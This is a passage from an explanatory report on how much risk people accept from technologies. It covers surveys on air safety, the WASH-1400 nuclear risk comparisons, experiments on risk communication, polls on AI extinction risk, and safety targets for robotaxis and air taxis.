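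The multipliers are only rough guides. Respondents wanted police work to be 12 to 15 times safer but were nearly satisfied with the safety of handguns, which they rated the riskiest item. The link between acceptable risk and benefit had also disappeared. Fox-Glassman and Weber cautioned that both surveys were too small, and their participants too different, for exact comparisons. Multipliers of 1.2 or 1.4 are not reliable measures of how much more danger passengers would tolerate, but these respondents were clearly not asking for safer airlines.

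### Do people demand more safety in the air?

In a survey published by three economists in 2004, people were consistently willing to pay more than twice as much for a given reduction in risk when travelling by air as when travelling by taxi. An important reason was that many people suffer more mentally when they fly and would pay to reduce that. Lack of control is unlikely to explain much of the difference, because a taxi passenger isn't driving either.

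Paying to feel less afraid is different from paying for a lower risk of death. A nervous passenger might get as much relief from a calm announcement during turbulence as from a safer engine. Respondents also offered more for the same reduction in risk when the original price was higher, so their answers partly reflect the prices they had in mind. *Willingness to pay for safety improvements in passenger air travel* (2017) also provides some evidence that demand weakens as flying gets safer, because people in its choice experiments would pay less for an improvement when the initial level of safety was higher.

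Within two weeks of the midair collision near Washington in January 2025, AP-NORC (2025) polled 1,112 American adults and found that 64% considered planes very or somewhat safe, down from 71% in January 2024. But the share who considered cars safe fell even more, from 72% to 63%, so the collision may not explain the whole drop for planes. Each poll had a margin of error of roughly 4 points, so a difference of up to about 6 points could be chance. The earlier poll was also taken at an uneasy time, after manufacturing problems with Boeing aircraft, according to AP-NORC's *Most continue to view air travel as a safe mode of transportation* (2025).

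Later polls show no lasting collapse in confidence. In March 2025, seven in ten Americans called flying safe, according to CBS News' *Most Americans say flying is safe, particularly those who do it often* (2025). Their ratings of airlines' safety record were much the same as in 2014, shortly after Malaysia Airlines Flight 370 disappeared. In 2026, after a crash at LaGuardia Airport in New York, 77% rated that record good or excellent, about the same share as in January 2025, according to YouGov's *Republicans get more blame than Democrats for partial government shutdown* (2026). The travel website The Points Guy (2026) reported that 74% called flying safe, which it described as a big improvement on 2025, but it had changed pollsters since then.

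In YouGov's *Air Travel* (2026), 63% of Americans called high ticket prices a major problem, while 34% said the same of inadequate aircraft safety. A third of the public is a large share, but safety also ranked below hidden fees, delays and long security lines.

CBS News found that more people called driving safe than called flying safe. In YouGov's *Transportation* (2026), which did not ask about planes, 75% called driving safe. Many people seem not to know how much safer flying is, or to have something other than death rates in mind when they answer. Someone who wants a new technology to be "as safe as flying" may therefore be picturing a risk closer to that of driving. Other experiments have tested whether telling people the real figures changes what they accept.

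### Control, benefit and trust

When Fox-Glassman and Weber separated the effects of the nine characteristics, greater control went with higher perceived risk. Each extra point of control on the seven-point scale added about 15 points to the risk rating, partly because people saw smoking and handguns as both controllable and very dangerous. This doesn't fit the common explanation that people worry more about planes than cars because drivers can respond to danger, such as by slowing down in the rain, and airline passengers can't. Respondents in 2013 did rate cars as more controllable than airlines. Control might matter more for whom people blame, and whether they expect someone else to act, than for how large they think a risk is.

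Benefits help explain why people tolerate dangerous technologies at all, but not how much risk they accept from each. In 2013, respondents rated cars as more beneficial than airlines and still wanted cars to be several times safer.

Passengers can't control the aircraft, so they have to rely on the people who do. In February 2025, 84% of Americans had at least moderate confidence in pilots to maintain air safety, and 74% had the same confidence in airlines. Neither figure had changed from the year before, despite the collision. Confidence in federal agencies fell from 62% to 55%, and AP-NORC traced the drop to Democrats, among whom it fell from 73% under the Biden administration to 60%.

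By March 2026, a partisan gap had also appeared in ratings of airline safety, which 88% of Republicans and 72% of Democrats called good or excellent. The parties had barely differed a year earlier, and their members fly on the same airlines. Trust seems to depend on who is in charge as well as on how many aircraft crash. If that holds for other technologies, a company or regulator could lose public acceptance even if the risk stayed the same.

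### Where AI falls on the same scales

AI is hard to place at a single point on these scales because its risks vary. A chatbot's wrong answer usually affects one person, who chose to use the chatbot and can often check the answer. A system that screens job applicants affects people who may not know it exists. A catastrophe caused by advanced AI would be new, involuntary, hard for an individual to avoid and possibly fatal to a great many people. That last risk closely resembles nuclear power in the 1970s, which *Rating the Risks* places at or near the extreme on every undesirable characteristic.

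Nuclear power suggests that familiarity and dread can change separately. In 1978 it was an outlier on unfamiliarity, and by 2013 it ranked tenth out of 30 risks, but respondents still dreaded it more than any of the others. Everyday use could make AI familiar without making people any calmer about a catastrophe. Dread of aviation did decline, but aviation had the advantage of decades of visibly falling death rates.

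The old contrast between experts and the public also needs care when applied to AI. In the 1970s, experts could base their risk ratings of most activities on annual deaths, which gave them a good reason to disagree with the public. Nobody has a comparable count for an AI catastrophe that has not happened, so if AI experts are more or less worried than the public, misread statistics can't explain the gap. Experts may also gain more from the technology, through their work or investments, than the people they are reassuring.

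### A public demand or an engineering achievement?

Aviation's level of safety probably reflects, at least partly, how much risk passengers would tolerate. From the early 1950s to the mid-1990s, the distance that passengers flew on American airlines grew almost 35-fold, but the number killed stayed at about 110 a year on average. If the risk per mile had stayed the same, about 3,850 passengers a year would have been dying by the mid-1990s, and so many people probably wouldn't have kept flying. After a DC-10 crashed at Sioux City, Iowa, in 1989, ticket sales for flights on that model fell by 36% within two weeks. Airlines that wanted to grow therefore had good reason to prevent crashes, even if few passengers could have named an acceptable death rate.

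Public demand is a less convincing explanation for the exact level of safety aviation has reached. The risk per boarding has fallen steeply since the 1970s, and the people surveyed in 2013 would have accepted slightly more risk than they had. They also judged the existing risk of most other activities acceptable, so people may get used to whatever level of safety an industry provides. If so, engineers, regulators and investigators made flying safer, and passengers then came to expect that safety.

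Regulators have also kept spending on air safety after flying became very safe. Researchers who examined American regulations and recalls from 2002 to 2009 found that spending on new rules was higher, relative to deaths, for airlines and buses than for cars and private aircraft. Public dread may have created political pressure for this spending, or aviation may have had better fixes available. The two airline accident investigations they studied led to changes that cost less per expected death prevented than two car recalls did.

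The airline record shows how safe an industry can become when it loses customers after a crash and its engineers know how to prevent crashes. It is weak evidence that the public would refuse anything less safe, so it can't by itself establish how much risk people would accept from AI.

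## Does comparing a new risk with a familiar one change what people accept?

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), better known as WASH-1400, compared the danger of nuclear power with that of air crashes and meteorites. About 50 commercial reactors were running in the United States, and none had released a significant amount of radioactivity, so Norman Rasmussen of MIT and his team could not estimate the risk from past accidents. Instead, they traced the sequences of failures that could melt a reactor's core, estimated how often equipment and operators would fail, and combined the results. They concluded that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation.

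The executive summary compared the 100 reactors expected by about 1980 with other sources of disaster:

| Event | Kills 100 or more | Kills 1,000 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Air crash | once in 2 years | once in 2,000 years |
| Fire | once in 7 years | once in 200 years |
| Hurricane | once in 5 years | once in 25 years |
| Earthquake | once in 20 years | once in 50 years |
| Meteorite | once in 100,000 years | once in 1,000,000 years |
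| Accident at one of 100 reactors | once in 100,000 years | once in 1,000,000 years |

The summary said the study made "no judgment on the acceptability of nuclear risks" and left that to a broader part of society. But few readers would conclude that reactors might be too dangerous after seeing their risk ranked level with that of meteorites. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's own history, some officials at the Atomic Energy Commission, which began the study, had wanted such comparisons to prove that reactors were safe.

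The table counted only people who would die soon after an accident, because nobody had figures for the long-term deaths from fires or air crashes. This favoured reactors. For an accident with a one-in-a-million chance per reactor per year, the study predicted fewer than ten prompt deaths but about 170 extra cancers a year. If that rate lasted for 30 years, the total would be about 5,000 cancers, which the table left out.

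The figures also rested on different evidence. Large air crashes were common enough to count, while the reactor figures were calculated. Reactors of this type had run for about 200 reactor-years without a core melt. Even if the true rate had been as high as one melt in 67 reactor-years, there would have been a 5% chance of seeing no melts in that time. The operating record was therefore too short to confirm a rate anywhere near as low as one in 20,000 reactor-years.

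### The regulator withdraws its endorsement

Congressman Morris Udall wrote to the commission with misgivings about the study, particularly its summary. The commission then asked seven experts, chaired by physicist Harold Lewis, to review it. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called the study's method sound and an important advance. They could not tell whether its estimate of the chance of a core melt was too high or too low, but they were certain that it understated the uncertainty. One reason was that the study had not adequately dealt with single causes that disable several safety systems at once. Such causes can also undermine the calculations for aircraft.

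Lewis and colleagues were harsher about the executive summary, which was by far the most widely read part among policymakers and the public. They found that it described the study poorly, did not convey the full consequences of an accident and included too little about uncertainty. They also reported that people had misused the study to judge whether reactor risks were acceptable.

The commission praised the study in 1975 as "soundly based and impressive", but in January 1979 its chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent Congress a policy statement that withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the study's summary. The commission also said it no longer considered the study's estimate of the overall risk reliable. It told its staff that any comparison using the study's overall results had to show the wide uncertainty and note how hard it is to be confident in estimates far below what experience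 can confirm. The commission still supported the method itself, for example for identifying the accident sequences that matter most.

The dispute was about whether the comparison was accurate and fair. About a decade later, researchers began to test whether such comparisons change people's minds, using hazards other than nuclear power.

### A ranking of comparisons

In the 1980s the Chemical Manufacturers Association, an American trade body, commissioned a manual for plant managers who had to explain their emissions to the neighbours. One of its authors, Peter Sandman, later recalled that the association had mainly wanted the tables of risks in the appendices, and that he and his co-authors wrote the rest to soften them. Covello, Slovic and Sandman (1988), in *Risk Communication, Risk Statistics, and Risk Comparisons*, sorted 14 kinds of comparison into five ranks:

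| Rank | What the manager compares |
|---|---|
| 1 (most acceptable) | The same risk at two times; the risk with an official standard; different estimates of the same risk |
| 2 | Acting with not acting; alternative solutions to the same problem; the same risk in other places |
| 3 | Average risk with peak risk; one source of a harm with all its sources |
| 4 | Risk with cost; risk with benefit; workers' risk with neighbours' risk; the risk with others from the same plant; the risk with other causes of the same disease |
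| 5 (rarely acceptable) | Unrelated risks |

The ranking depends on whether a comparison seems to decide for the audience that they should accept the risk. The manual's chapter *Purposes for Providing Risk Comparisons* gives the example of a manager who tells people at a public meeting that the plant's emissions are less dangerous than their drive to the meeting. The audience is likely to take this to mean that the emissions must be acceptable and that anyone who drives has given up the right to object. The chapter calls this argument false and warns that it will provoke outrage unless the audience already trusts the speaker. Peanut butter can contain a natural carcinogen, but the chapter considers comparisons with it just as bad or worse, because few people think of peanut butter as dangerous.

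A comparison between AI and flying would fall in the bottom rank because the two risks are unrelated. It would belong in the top rank only if a regulator had made the airline figure an official limit for AI and a company was reporting how its system's risk compared with that limit.

Covello and colleagues based the ranking on experience rather than experiments, and Sandman has written that later research did not support all of its "seat-of-the-pants conclusions".

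### The ranking fails its tests

The manual illustrates each kind of comparison with statements by the manager of an imaginary plant that emits ethylene oxide, a gas used to sterilise surgical instruments. Even the experts struggled with the units. The manual first gives the risk as 0.007 extra cancers a year among 3,500 people, but several of the sample statements spread the same 0.007 over 70 years, which makes the risk 70 times smaller.

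Roth, Morgan and colleagues (1990), in *What Do We Know About Making Risk Comparisons?*, asked four diverse groups of people to rate 14 of these statements on seven measures of acceptability. Participants imagined they were advising a plant manager who was about to speak to a concerned but calm community. None of the seven measures correlated with the manual's ranking. The comparison of unrelated risks, which the manual had ranked last, did relatively well.

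Slovic, Kraus and Covello (1990), two of whom had helped produce the ranking, replied in *What Should We Know about Making Risk Comparisons?* They conceded that critics might have been wrong to dismiss comparisons of unrelated risks. But they noted that Roth and colleagues had tested only one scenario, and they expected such comparisons to do worse with more hostile audiences. They also pointed out that the statement about unrelated risks was unusually careful because it was explicitly meant only to put the size of the risk in context, whereas many real comparisons are meant to show that a risk is acceptable.

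Branden Johnson later tested both objections in *Are Some Risk Comparisons More Effective Under Conflict?* (2003). He gave the statements to more than 200 New Jersey residents and added a scenario with an unfamiliar manager and a conflict in the town. The ratings still did not match the ranking. The residents also disagreed so much about which comparisons were best that no single ranking could have fitted them all.

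*Risk Comparisons, Conflict, and Risk Acceptability Claims* (Johnson, 2004) reports a study in which 303 New Jersey residents rated ten risk comparisons. Some participants also saw the sentence "So our factory's risks should be acceptable to you" after each comparison. The manual had warned against this claim, but adding it did not lower the ratings. Participants were equally likely to suspect an attempt at persuasion with or without it.

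These results suggest that people mind risk comparisons much less than the manual warned, but they do not show that comparisons persuade anyone. In the 2004 experiment, reading the comparisons did not significantly reduce people's estimates of the factory's risk, although it raised their estimates of its benefits. People who read the extra sentence in the conflict scenario found the risk less acceptable than people in the calm scenario did, so pressing the point may backfire with an already angry audience.

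### A lower risk can still be unacceptable

People can understand a number without changing their view of how large the risk is, and can decide that a risk is small without accepting it. *Evaluation of Risk Perception and Risk-Comparison Information Regarding Dietary Radionuclides*, a survey about radioactivity in food after the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, measured understanding, perceived risk and acceptance separately. Depending on where people lived and which comparison they saw, 26% to 42% showed an objective understanding of the information, while 42% to 61% accepted the risk, so some people must have accepted it without understanding the figures.

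In their reply, Slovic and colleagues described an experiment that separates the last two outcomes. They asked 117 people to act as jurors in an imaginary case against a company whose asbestos insulation was in a school. All the jurors read that three years at the school added 0.23 deaths per million students over a lifetime. A second group also saw a table of other lifetime risks per million people: 88,000 deaths from smoking a pack a day for 20 years, 170 from a daily diet drink with saccharin, 11 from eating peanut butter every day and 4 from living in a brick house. An expert for the company told this group he would let his own family attend the school. A third group also heard an expert for the school criticise the comparison.

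| Information | Jurors | Average risk rating (1–7) | Guilty verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk figure only | 30 | 3.53 | 54% |
| The same jurors, after seeing the comparisons | 30 | 2.13 | 45% |
| Risk figure, comparisons and company's expert | 27 | 2.48 | 30% |
| All of these and school's expert | 60 | 3.53 | 52% |

The comparisons made the risk seem smaller, even though they included peanut butter. In the first group, 21 of the 30 jurors lowered their risk rating after seeing them, and none raised it. But only two changed their verdict from guilty to not guilty on whether the company had exposed the school to an unreasonable risk.

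Verdicts differed more between the first and second groups, at 54% and 30%. But the second group had also heard the company's expert, so the comparisons may not explain the whole difference. The first group may also have been reluctant to reverse a verdict they had just given. With about 30 people in each group, a few different verdicts could have changed these percentages considerably.

Jurors who heard the school's expert rebut the comparisons rated the risk as high as jurors who had seen none, even though he conceded that it might be very low. He argued that accepting one risk does not oblige anyone to accept a smaller one, particularly if it is involuntary and brings no benefit. He also questioned whether the average asbestos level captured the worst exposures. The jurors' ratings may mean that people who consider a risk unfair also call it large. If so, a survey question about size alone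 will also capture some of their views on acceptability.

*Stability and Inoculation of Risk Comparisons' Effects Under Conflict* (Johnson, 2002) repeated the experiment with the same materials and found much weaker effects. The comparisons and the criticism again moved people's views in opposite directions, but they shifted only a minority of judgements. Demographics and existing beliefs, such as how likely people thought cancer was after any exposure to a carcinogen, mattered more. When the company's expert answered likely criticisms in advance, jurors seemed less likely to change their views after hearing those criticisms.

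This is a problem for anyone who hopes to settle an argument about AI by citing the airline record. The jurors judged a contested risk that somebody else had imposed on children, and a short rebuttal was enough to cancel the comparison's effect. In public arguments about AI, there will be people ready to rebut the comparison with airlines.

### How a reference point could change the answer

Comparisons may work because tiny probabilities are hard to judge by themselves, or in psychologists' terms, have low evaluability. The jurors who saw only the figure of 0.23 deaths per million rated the risk near the middle of the scale, and more than half found the company guilty. *Making Low Probabilities Useful* (Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman, 2001) tested whether people could use the probability of a serious accident to judge how safe a chemical plant was. People could distinguish between low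 probabilities only when they had fairly rich context, such as familiar situations at different points on the probability scale, which let them draw on their own feelings about risk.

*Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* found that comparisons appeared to help people assess the lowest risks. People also thought a risk was higher when they read it as a number out of 1,000 than when they read the same risk as a probability. Having something to compare the risk to narrowed that gap.

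A reference point could also change people's answers through anchoring, the tendency to give estimates close to a number one has just seen, even an irrelevant one. Suppose a survey asks what chance of an AI disaster people would accept. Someone who has just read that the risk of dying on a flight is 1 in 30 million might give a far stricter limit than if they had read about the yearly risk from driving, even though their preferences haven't changed.

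Experiments with risk ladders show that presentation can change how threatening a risk seems, although they do not directly test anchoring on a number. A risk ladder is a chart with low exposures at the bottom and high ones at the top. In *High Risk or Low*, Sandman, Weinstein and Miller (1994) asked New Jersey homeowners to imagine that their homes contained a certain level of radon or asbestos. In both experiments, the same level seemed more threatening when it appeared three-quarters of the way up the ladder than when it appeared one-quarter of the way up. Its position affected intentions to act less reliably, with a significant effect in only one experiment.

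Homeowners responded similarly to 15 fibres per litre and 450 fibres per cubic foot, which are roughly the same concentration, so the size of the number made no difference. This is some reason to doubt that people simply follow whatever figure they are shown, though a person's own test result differs from a reference point.

If comparing AI with aviation makes a small probability easier to judge, people's answers after the comparison may be a better guide to what they want than their answers without it. But if people are anchoring on the number in the question, their answers mostly reflect that number. Researchers could separate the two effects by asking randomly chosen groups the same question about AI, with either no comparison, a mention of flying, the airline death rate, or an irrelevant number of the same size. Another group could be given driving as the comparison. If that group asked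 for AI to be as safe as driving, people may be agreeing to whichever familiar standard they are offered.

Neither mechanism is likely to have much effect on someone who isn't thinking about probability. Sunstein (2002) argues in *Probability Neglect* that people with intense emotions tend to focus on how bad an outcome would be and pay too little attention to how likely it is. Large differences in probability still matter to them, but less than standard theory predicts. Sunstein regards this as a partial failure of reason, but thinks focusing on the worst case may be sensible when nobody can assign a probability. People who reject an airline comparison for an AI catastrophe may be neglecting its probability, or they may reasonably doubt that anyone knows it.

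### Messages about AI

Research on how people respond to messages about AI risk has measured outcomes other than acceptance. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people to see which themes could mobilise the public. Risks to jobs and children did best, and the risk of human extinction did worst in every demographic group. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people struggle to engage with extinction partly because nothing in their experience resembles it. Comparing it with a familiar risk might help them engage, but it could also make the danger seem ordinary.

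The low score for extinction does not mean people accept the risk. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which about 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI. Someone can consider a risk intolerable and still see no point in campaigning about it.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed the audience before and after a Harvard event where Soares presented his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. Of about 180 people who attended, 89 completed both surveys. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 kept them the same. The effect was largest among the 15 people who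 had heard only a little about the subject, nine of whom raised their estimates.

The event probably changed the views of some of the audience, at least for the evening. But they had chosen to attend a talk about extinction, and there was no control group. Some may also have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, although the survey was anonymous. The main question measured how likely they thought a catastrophe was, and nobody asked them what probability they would accept.

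The Harvard survey did contain one risk comparison. It asked whether people agreed with a 2023 statement by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, that preventing human extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside dangers like pandemics and nuclear war. Agreement was 93% before the event and 96% afterwards. In a 2023 poll, 70% of American voters had agreed with the same statement. Everyone in both surveys saw the same wording, so we can't tell from either whether mentioning pandemics and nuclear war made people more likely to agree.

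## What happened when self-driving cars and air taxis were held to aviation's standard?

Engineers proposed an aviation-style safety target for self-driving cars, researchers asked people how safe the cars would have to be, and people in some cities can now choose whether to ride in one. The target can therefore be compared with people's answers and their choices, which was not possible in the experiments on factories and asbestos. Air taxis are not as far along, but aviation regulators already have authority over them because they are aircraft.

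### A thousand times safer than people

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, put the chance of a death at one in a million per hour of human driving. All three worked for Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving technology. They believed society was unlikely to tolerate deaths caused by machines, and thought it "reasonable to assume" that the rate would have to fall a thousandfold, to one in a billion per hour. They explained in a footnote that aviation standards and the death rate from air bags had inspired this estimate, and gave one in a billion as the probability of a wing coming off in mid-air.

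They estimated that a company would have to drive about 30 billion miles to demonstrate such a low rate, so they wanted another way to establish safety. They proposed mathematical rules for careful driving, based on the legal duty of care, and aimed to guarantee that a car following the rules would never cause a crash. The car could still be in one, because a car surrounded by traffic can't escape if another car swerves into it.

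Aviation guidance supports a much looser figure, because one in a billion applies to a single failure condition. The limit for all catastrophic system failures together is one in 10 million flight hours. If Mobileye had used that limit, its cars would have needed to be ten times safer than its estimate for human drivers, and by the same calculation, about 300 million miles of driving would have been enough to show it. Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026.

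Mobileye's starting figure also looks too high for the United States. The country has about 40,000 road deaths a year over 93 billion hours of driving, or one per 2.3 million hours, so reaching one per billion hours would take a 430-fold improvement. American airline passengers die at a rate of about four per billion hours, so a car that met Mobileye's target would be roughly four times as safe as an airliner per hour of travel.

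### How much more do people ask of a machine?

There is some evidence that people react more strongly when a machine is at fault. *Psychological roadblocks to the adoption of self-driving vehicles* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2017) listed overreaction to accidents as one of three obstacles facing the technology. In polls by the American Automobile Association, the share of Americans too afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63% in late 2017 to 73% in April 2018, after deaths involving Uber and Tesla vehicles. But we can't infer from a rise in fear what death rate people would accept.

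*How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) describes earlier research in which people chose between two vaccines. One had a 2% chance of failing, and the other had a 1% chance of failing plus a 0.01% chance of causing harm itself. People preferred the first, so they gave up protection for 100 people in 10,000 to spare one from harm by the vaccine. Many unprotected people would never fall ill, so this doesn't mean they considered that harm 100 times worse than the disease. The effect concerns products meant to protect people, so it may apply more strongly to self-driving cars if companies sell them as safety devices.

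In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) compared the risks that people in China would accept from human-driven and self-driving cars. They analysed answers from 499 people whom interviewers had approached in places such as parks, bus stations and shopping malls. About half answered questions about human-driven cars and the rest about self-driving ones. Everyone first read statistics on road deaths, then rated a series of risks, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people, on a four-point scale from "never accept" to "fully accept". The researchers fitted a curve to the share of people who found each risk easy to accept or fully acceptable, which let them work out how much lower the risk from self-driving cars had to be for the same share of people to accept it.

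The answer was a risk four to five times lower, which the researchers called the tolerable level. They set a second, "broadly acceptable" level at the risk that half of respondents would accept from self-driving cars, about a hundredth of the existing traffic risk. Insurance Journal (2018) reported that this second level is similar to the risk of rail travel and commercial aviation.

Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, repeated the survey with 549 people in South Korea and compared the two countries:

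| Yearly risk of death per person | China | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Actual risk on the roads | 1 in 5,300 | 1 in 12,000 |
| Risk half would accept from human-driven cars | 1 in 480,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Risk half would accept from self-driving cars | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 450,000 |
| Actual risk compared with that accepted from human-driven cars | 90 times higher | 8 times higher |
| Actual risk compared with that accepted from self-driving cars | 376 times higher | 38 times higher |

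Most of the very large demand for safety is unrelated to whether a machine is driving. Half of the Chinese respondents would not accept human-driven cars unless they became about 90 times safer, and self-driving cars raised that requirement by only a further factor of four. The increase was similar among the Koreans, although they would accept absolute risks several times higher. The extra safety people want from a machine therefore looks fairly similar in the two countries, and it is far below a thousandfold.

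These people also live with road risks well above those they called acceptable. The scale may exaggerate this gap, because the researchers counted "hard to accept" as a refusal. Someone who reluctantly puts up with a risk might choose that answer, and such a risk would be tolerable in the British regulator's sense.

Anger may not be the main reason for the extra factor. Liu, Wang and Vincent asked 292 Chinese students to imagine riding in either a human-driven or a self-driving taxi, described as being as safe as the average human driver. The students found the risk less acceptable in the self-driving taxi. Lower trust explained the difference, rather than fear or dread. Perhaps they did not fully believe that the self-driving taxi was equally safe. If so, a good safety record could narrow the gap more easily than if the cause were moral outrage.

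Some practical reasons for a high safety target also don't depend on public feeling. Safe Autonomy (2023), a blog on self-driving car safety, sets out a case for cars 10 to 100 times safer than human drivers. A defect can affect every car in a fleet and expose the company to very large legal claims. Developers also can't be sure how safe a car is before they release it, so a large margin protects the public if they overestimate its safety. This uncertainty is a better argument than public anger for a strict initial target, but it justifies a smaller margin once the cars have a long record.

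### Safer than whom?

Shariff and colleagues tried to explain these demands in three studies from 2021 with 4,566 Americans. In the first, people chose how much safer than the average driver a car would have to be before they would ride in it. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer. They also demanded more from a self-driving car than from a human Uber or Lyft driver, at least at the higher levels of safety. The researchers attribute this to algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it performs as well as a person.

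Another reason is that people tend to overrate their own driving. The typical respondent in the first study thought 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. In *Safer than the average human driver (who is less safe than me)?* (Nees, 2019), an online survey of American drivers, most respondents also rated themselves safer than average. Most wanted self-driving cars to be safer than they believed themselves to be before they would feel reasonably safe in one, buy one, or allow them on public roads. Most people may therefore see a car that is safer than the average driver as less safe than driving themselves.

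The third study by Shariff and colleagues casts some doubt on this explanation. The researchers told half of the participants that people tend to overrate themselves. On average, this half rated themselves at the 61st percentile of drivers for safety, while the other half rated themselves at the 73rd. Those who had been told also asked for less safety from human drivers, but not significantly less from self-driving cars, even though inflated self-ratings go along with strict demands on machines.

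The demands in that study were also modest by aviation's standards. On average, people wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers, and a human driver to be safer than 68%. Someone safer than 79% of drivers is a good driver, but still far less safe than an airliner. How extreme people's demands seem depends partly on the form of the question, because a percentile scale can't express "a hundred times safer than average".

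A strict standard could lead to more deaths if it keeps safer cars off the road. Shariff and colleagues cite a RAND Corporation estimate that introducing self-driving cars when they are 10% safer than the average driver, instead of waiting for near-perfect safety, would save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years. This assumes that people would use them. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Schneier quotes an objection to this kind of argument: a company testing a cancer drug can't excuse the deaths it causes by pointing out that people would die of cancer anyway. He found both sides compelling. The objection is strongest for pedestrians and other drivers, who never agreed to take part in the trial.

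### People ride anyway

Waymo compares its robotaxis' crashes with the number expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same parts of the same cities. Over 271.3 million miles, the robotaxis had 82% fewer crashes that caused any injury and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death, regardless of who was at fault. In the more serious category, they had 3 crashes, compared with about 58 expected of human drivers.

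The table sets this record beside the standards people have proposed. The airline rows use the earlier comparison of American flying and driving.

| Standard or record | Times safer than human driving |
|---|---|
| Safety level at which 11% of Americans would ride (Shariff and colleagues) | 1.1 |
| Tolerable level in China (Liu and colleagues) | 4–5 |
| Robotaxi record, crashes with any injury (Waymo) | 5.6 |
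| American airlines, deaths per trip | 8 |
| Robotaxi record, crashes with serious injury or death (Waymo) | 19 |
| American airlines, deaths per hour | 47 |
| Broadly acceptable level in China (Liu and colleagues) | about 100 |
| American airlines, deaths per kilometre | 630 |
| Mobileye's target (Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues) | 1,000 |

The rows do not all count the same harm, so their order is only approximate. If robotaxis reduced deaths as much as they reduced serious crashes, they would be safer than flying per trip but more dangerous per hour or kilometre. Nobody can yet tell whether they do, because at the average American death rate, human drivers would cause only three or four deaths over 271 million miles, too few for a precise comparison. Even the 19-fold figure is based on only three crashes, and allowing for chance alone, the true figure could be anywhere between about 7 and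 90.

Waymo also produced these figures about its own product, though it used peer-reviewed methods and crash reports that outsiders can check. Some choices work against Waymo. For example, it doesn't adjust the human figures for serious crashes to account for unreported crashes. But the comparison with an average human driver works in its favour. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* points out that this average includes drunk and distracted drivers, and that the safety researcher Phil Koopman prefers a comparison with a "careful and competent" driver. Waymo would probably still do better than such a driver on serious crashes, but by a smaller margin.

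Robotaxis have therefore roughly met the tolerable level from the Chinese survey, but have not been shown to meet the hundredfold or thousandfold standards. People ride in them anyway. Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week in California in September 2026, 50% more than a year earlier (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). By then it was open to the public in 14 American cities, and tens of thousands of people had signed up in the three newest (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*).

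People may have meant what they told researchers, because those who ride in driverless taxis may be different people. In a University of Southern California survey of 1,280 Los Angeles County residents in early 2026, only 5% had used a driverless taxi in the past year, according to MyNewsLA's *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026). Only 9% considered such cars safe from crashes, the lowest rating for any form of transport in the survey. The small minority in the 2021 study who would accept a 10% improvement could easily account for all of today's passengers. To find out whether people ride in cars that fall short of their own standards, researchers would have to ask people for their standards and then track whether those same people ride.

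Riders may also care about dangers other than crashes. In the Los Angeles survey, 21% of women considered driverless taxis safe from harassment or crime, compared with 13% for Uber and Lyft. A woman travelling alone at night could reasonably care more about that than about a small difference in crash risk. Riders also don't seem to need to like the company. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* found that Americans' impression of Waymo worsened during 2026 while more of them considered using it.

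Unease remains common in places where few people have tried the cars. YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* found Britons the most wary, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars. Most Londoners also feel uncomfortable, though they tend to believe that the cars will one day be as safe as human-driven ones, according to YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?*

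Regulators have let Waymo's service grow without waiting for a thousandfold improvement. In August 2026, California's Public Utilities Commission approved its expansion to an area covering 18 counties. Federal rules require Waymo to report its crashes, and the national road safety regulator can investigate them. Before each release, the company decides whether its cars are safe enough using its own safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is not unreasonable. It does not treat its crash statistics as proof of this. Many people seem to want more outside control. A Texas poll found support for self-driving vehicles alongside demands for stronger safety standards and more company accountability (Ardary, 2026, *Poll*).

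### Air taxis and the missing pilot

Air taxis are small electric aircraft that take off vertically and are meant for short trips over cities. In September 2026 they were still moving from concept to regulatory preparation, according to the World Economic Forum's *When machines can make mid-flight decisions* (2026). The FAA issued a rule in October 2024 on pilots and operations for aircraft that take off vertically and then fly forward like an aeroplane. It has since chosen eight partners for a pilot programme and is simulating how air taxis could share airspace with conventional aircraft. Air taxis have no record of everyday passenger service to compare with what people say they want.

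Robotaxi companies built up a record on public roads while people argued about what standard to apply, but air taxi companies need an aviation regulator's approval before they can sell rides. The public therefore never has to decide whether to board an uncertified air taxi.

But aviation's design targets don't cover a pilot's judgement, and some air taxis may eventually fly without a pilot on board. The World Economic Forum article describes one that meets a thunderstorm over a city as communications deteriorate and another aircraft enters the same corridor. The software might have to choose a new route within seconds, and it could choose badly even if every component was working. Regulators would then have to decide whether a bad decision counts as a failure, and who had the authority to let the software make it.

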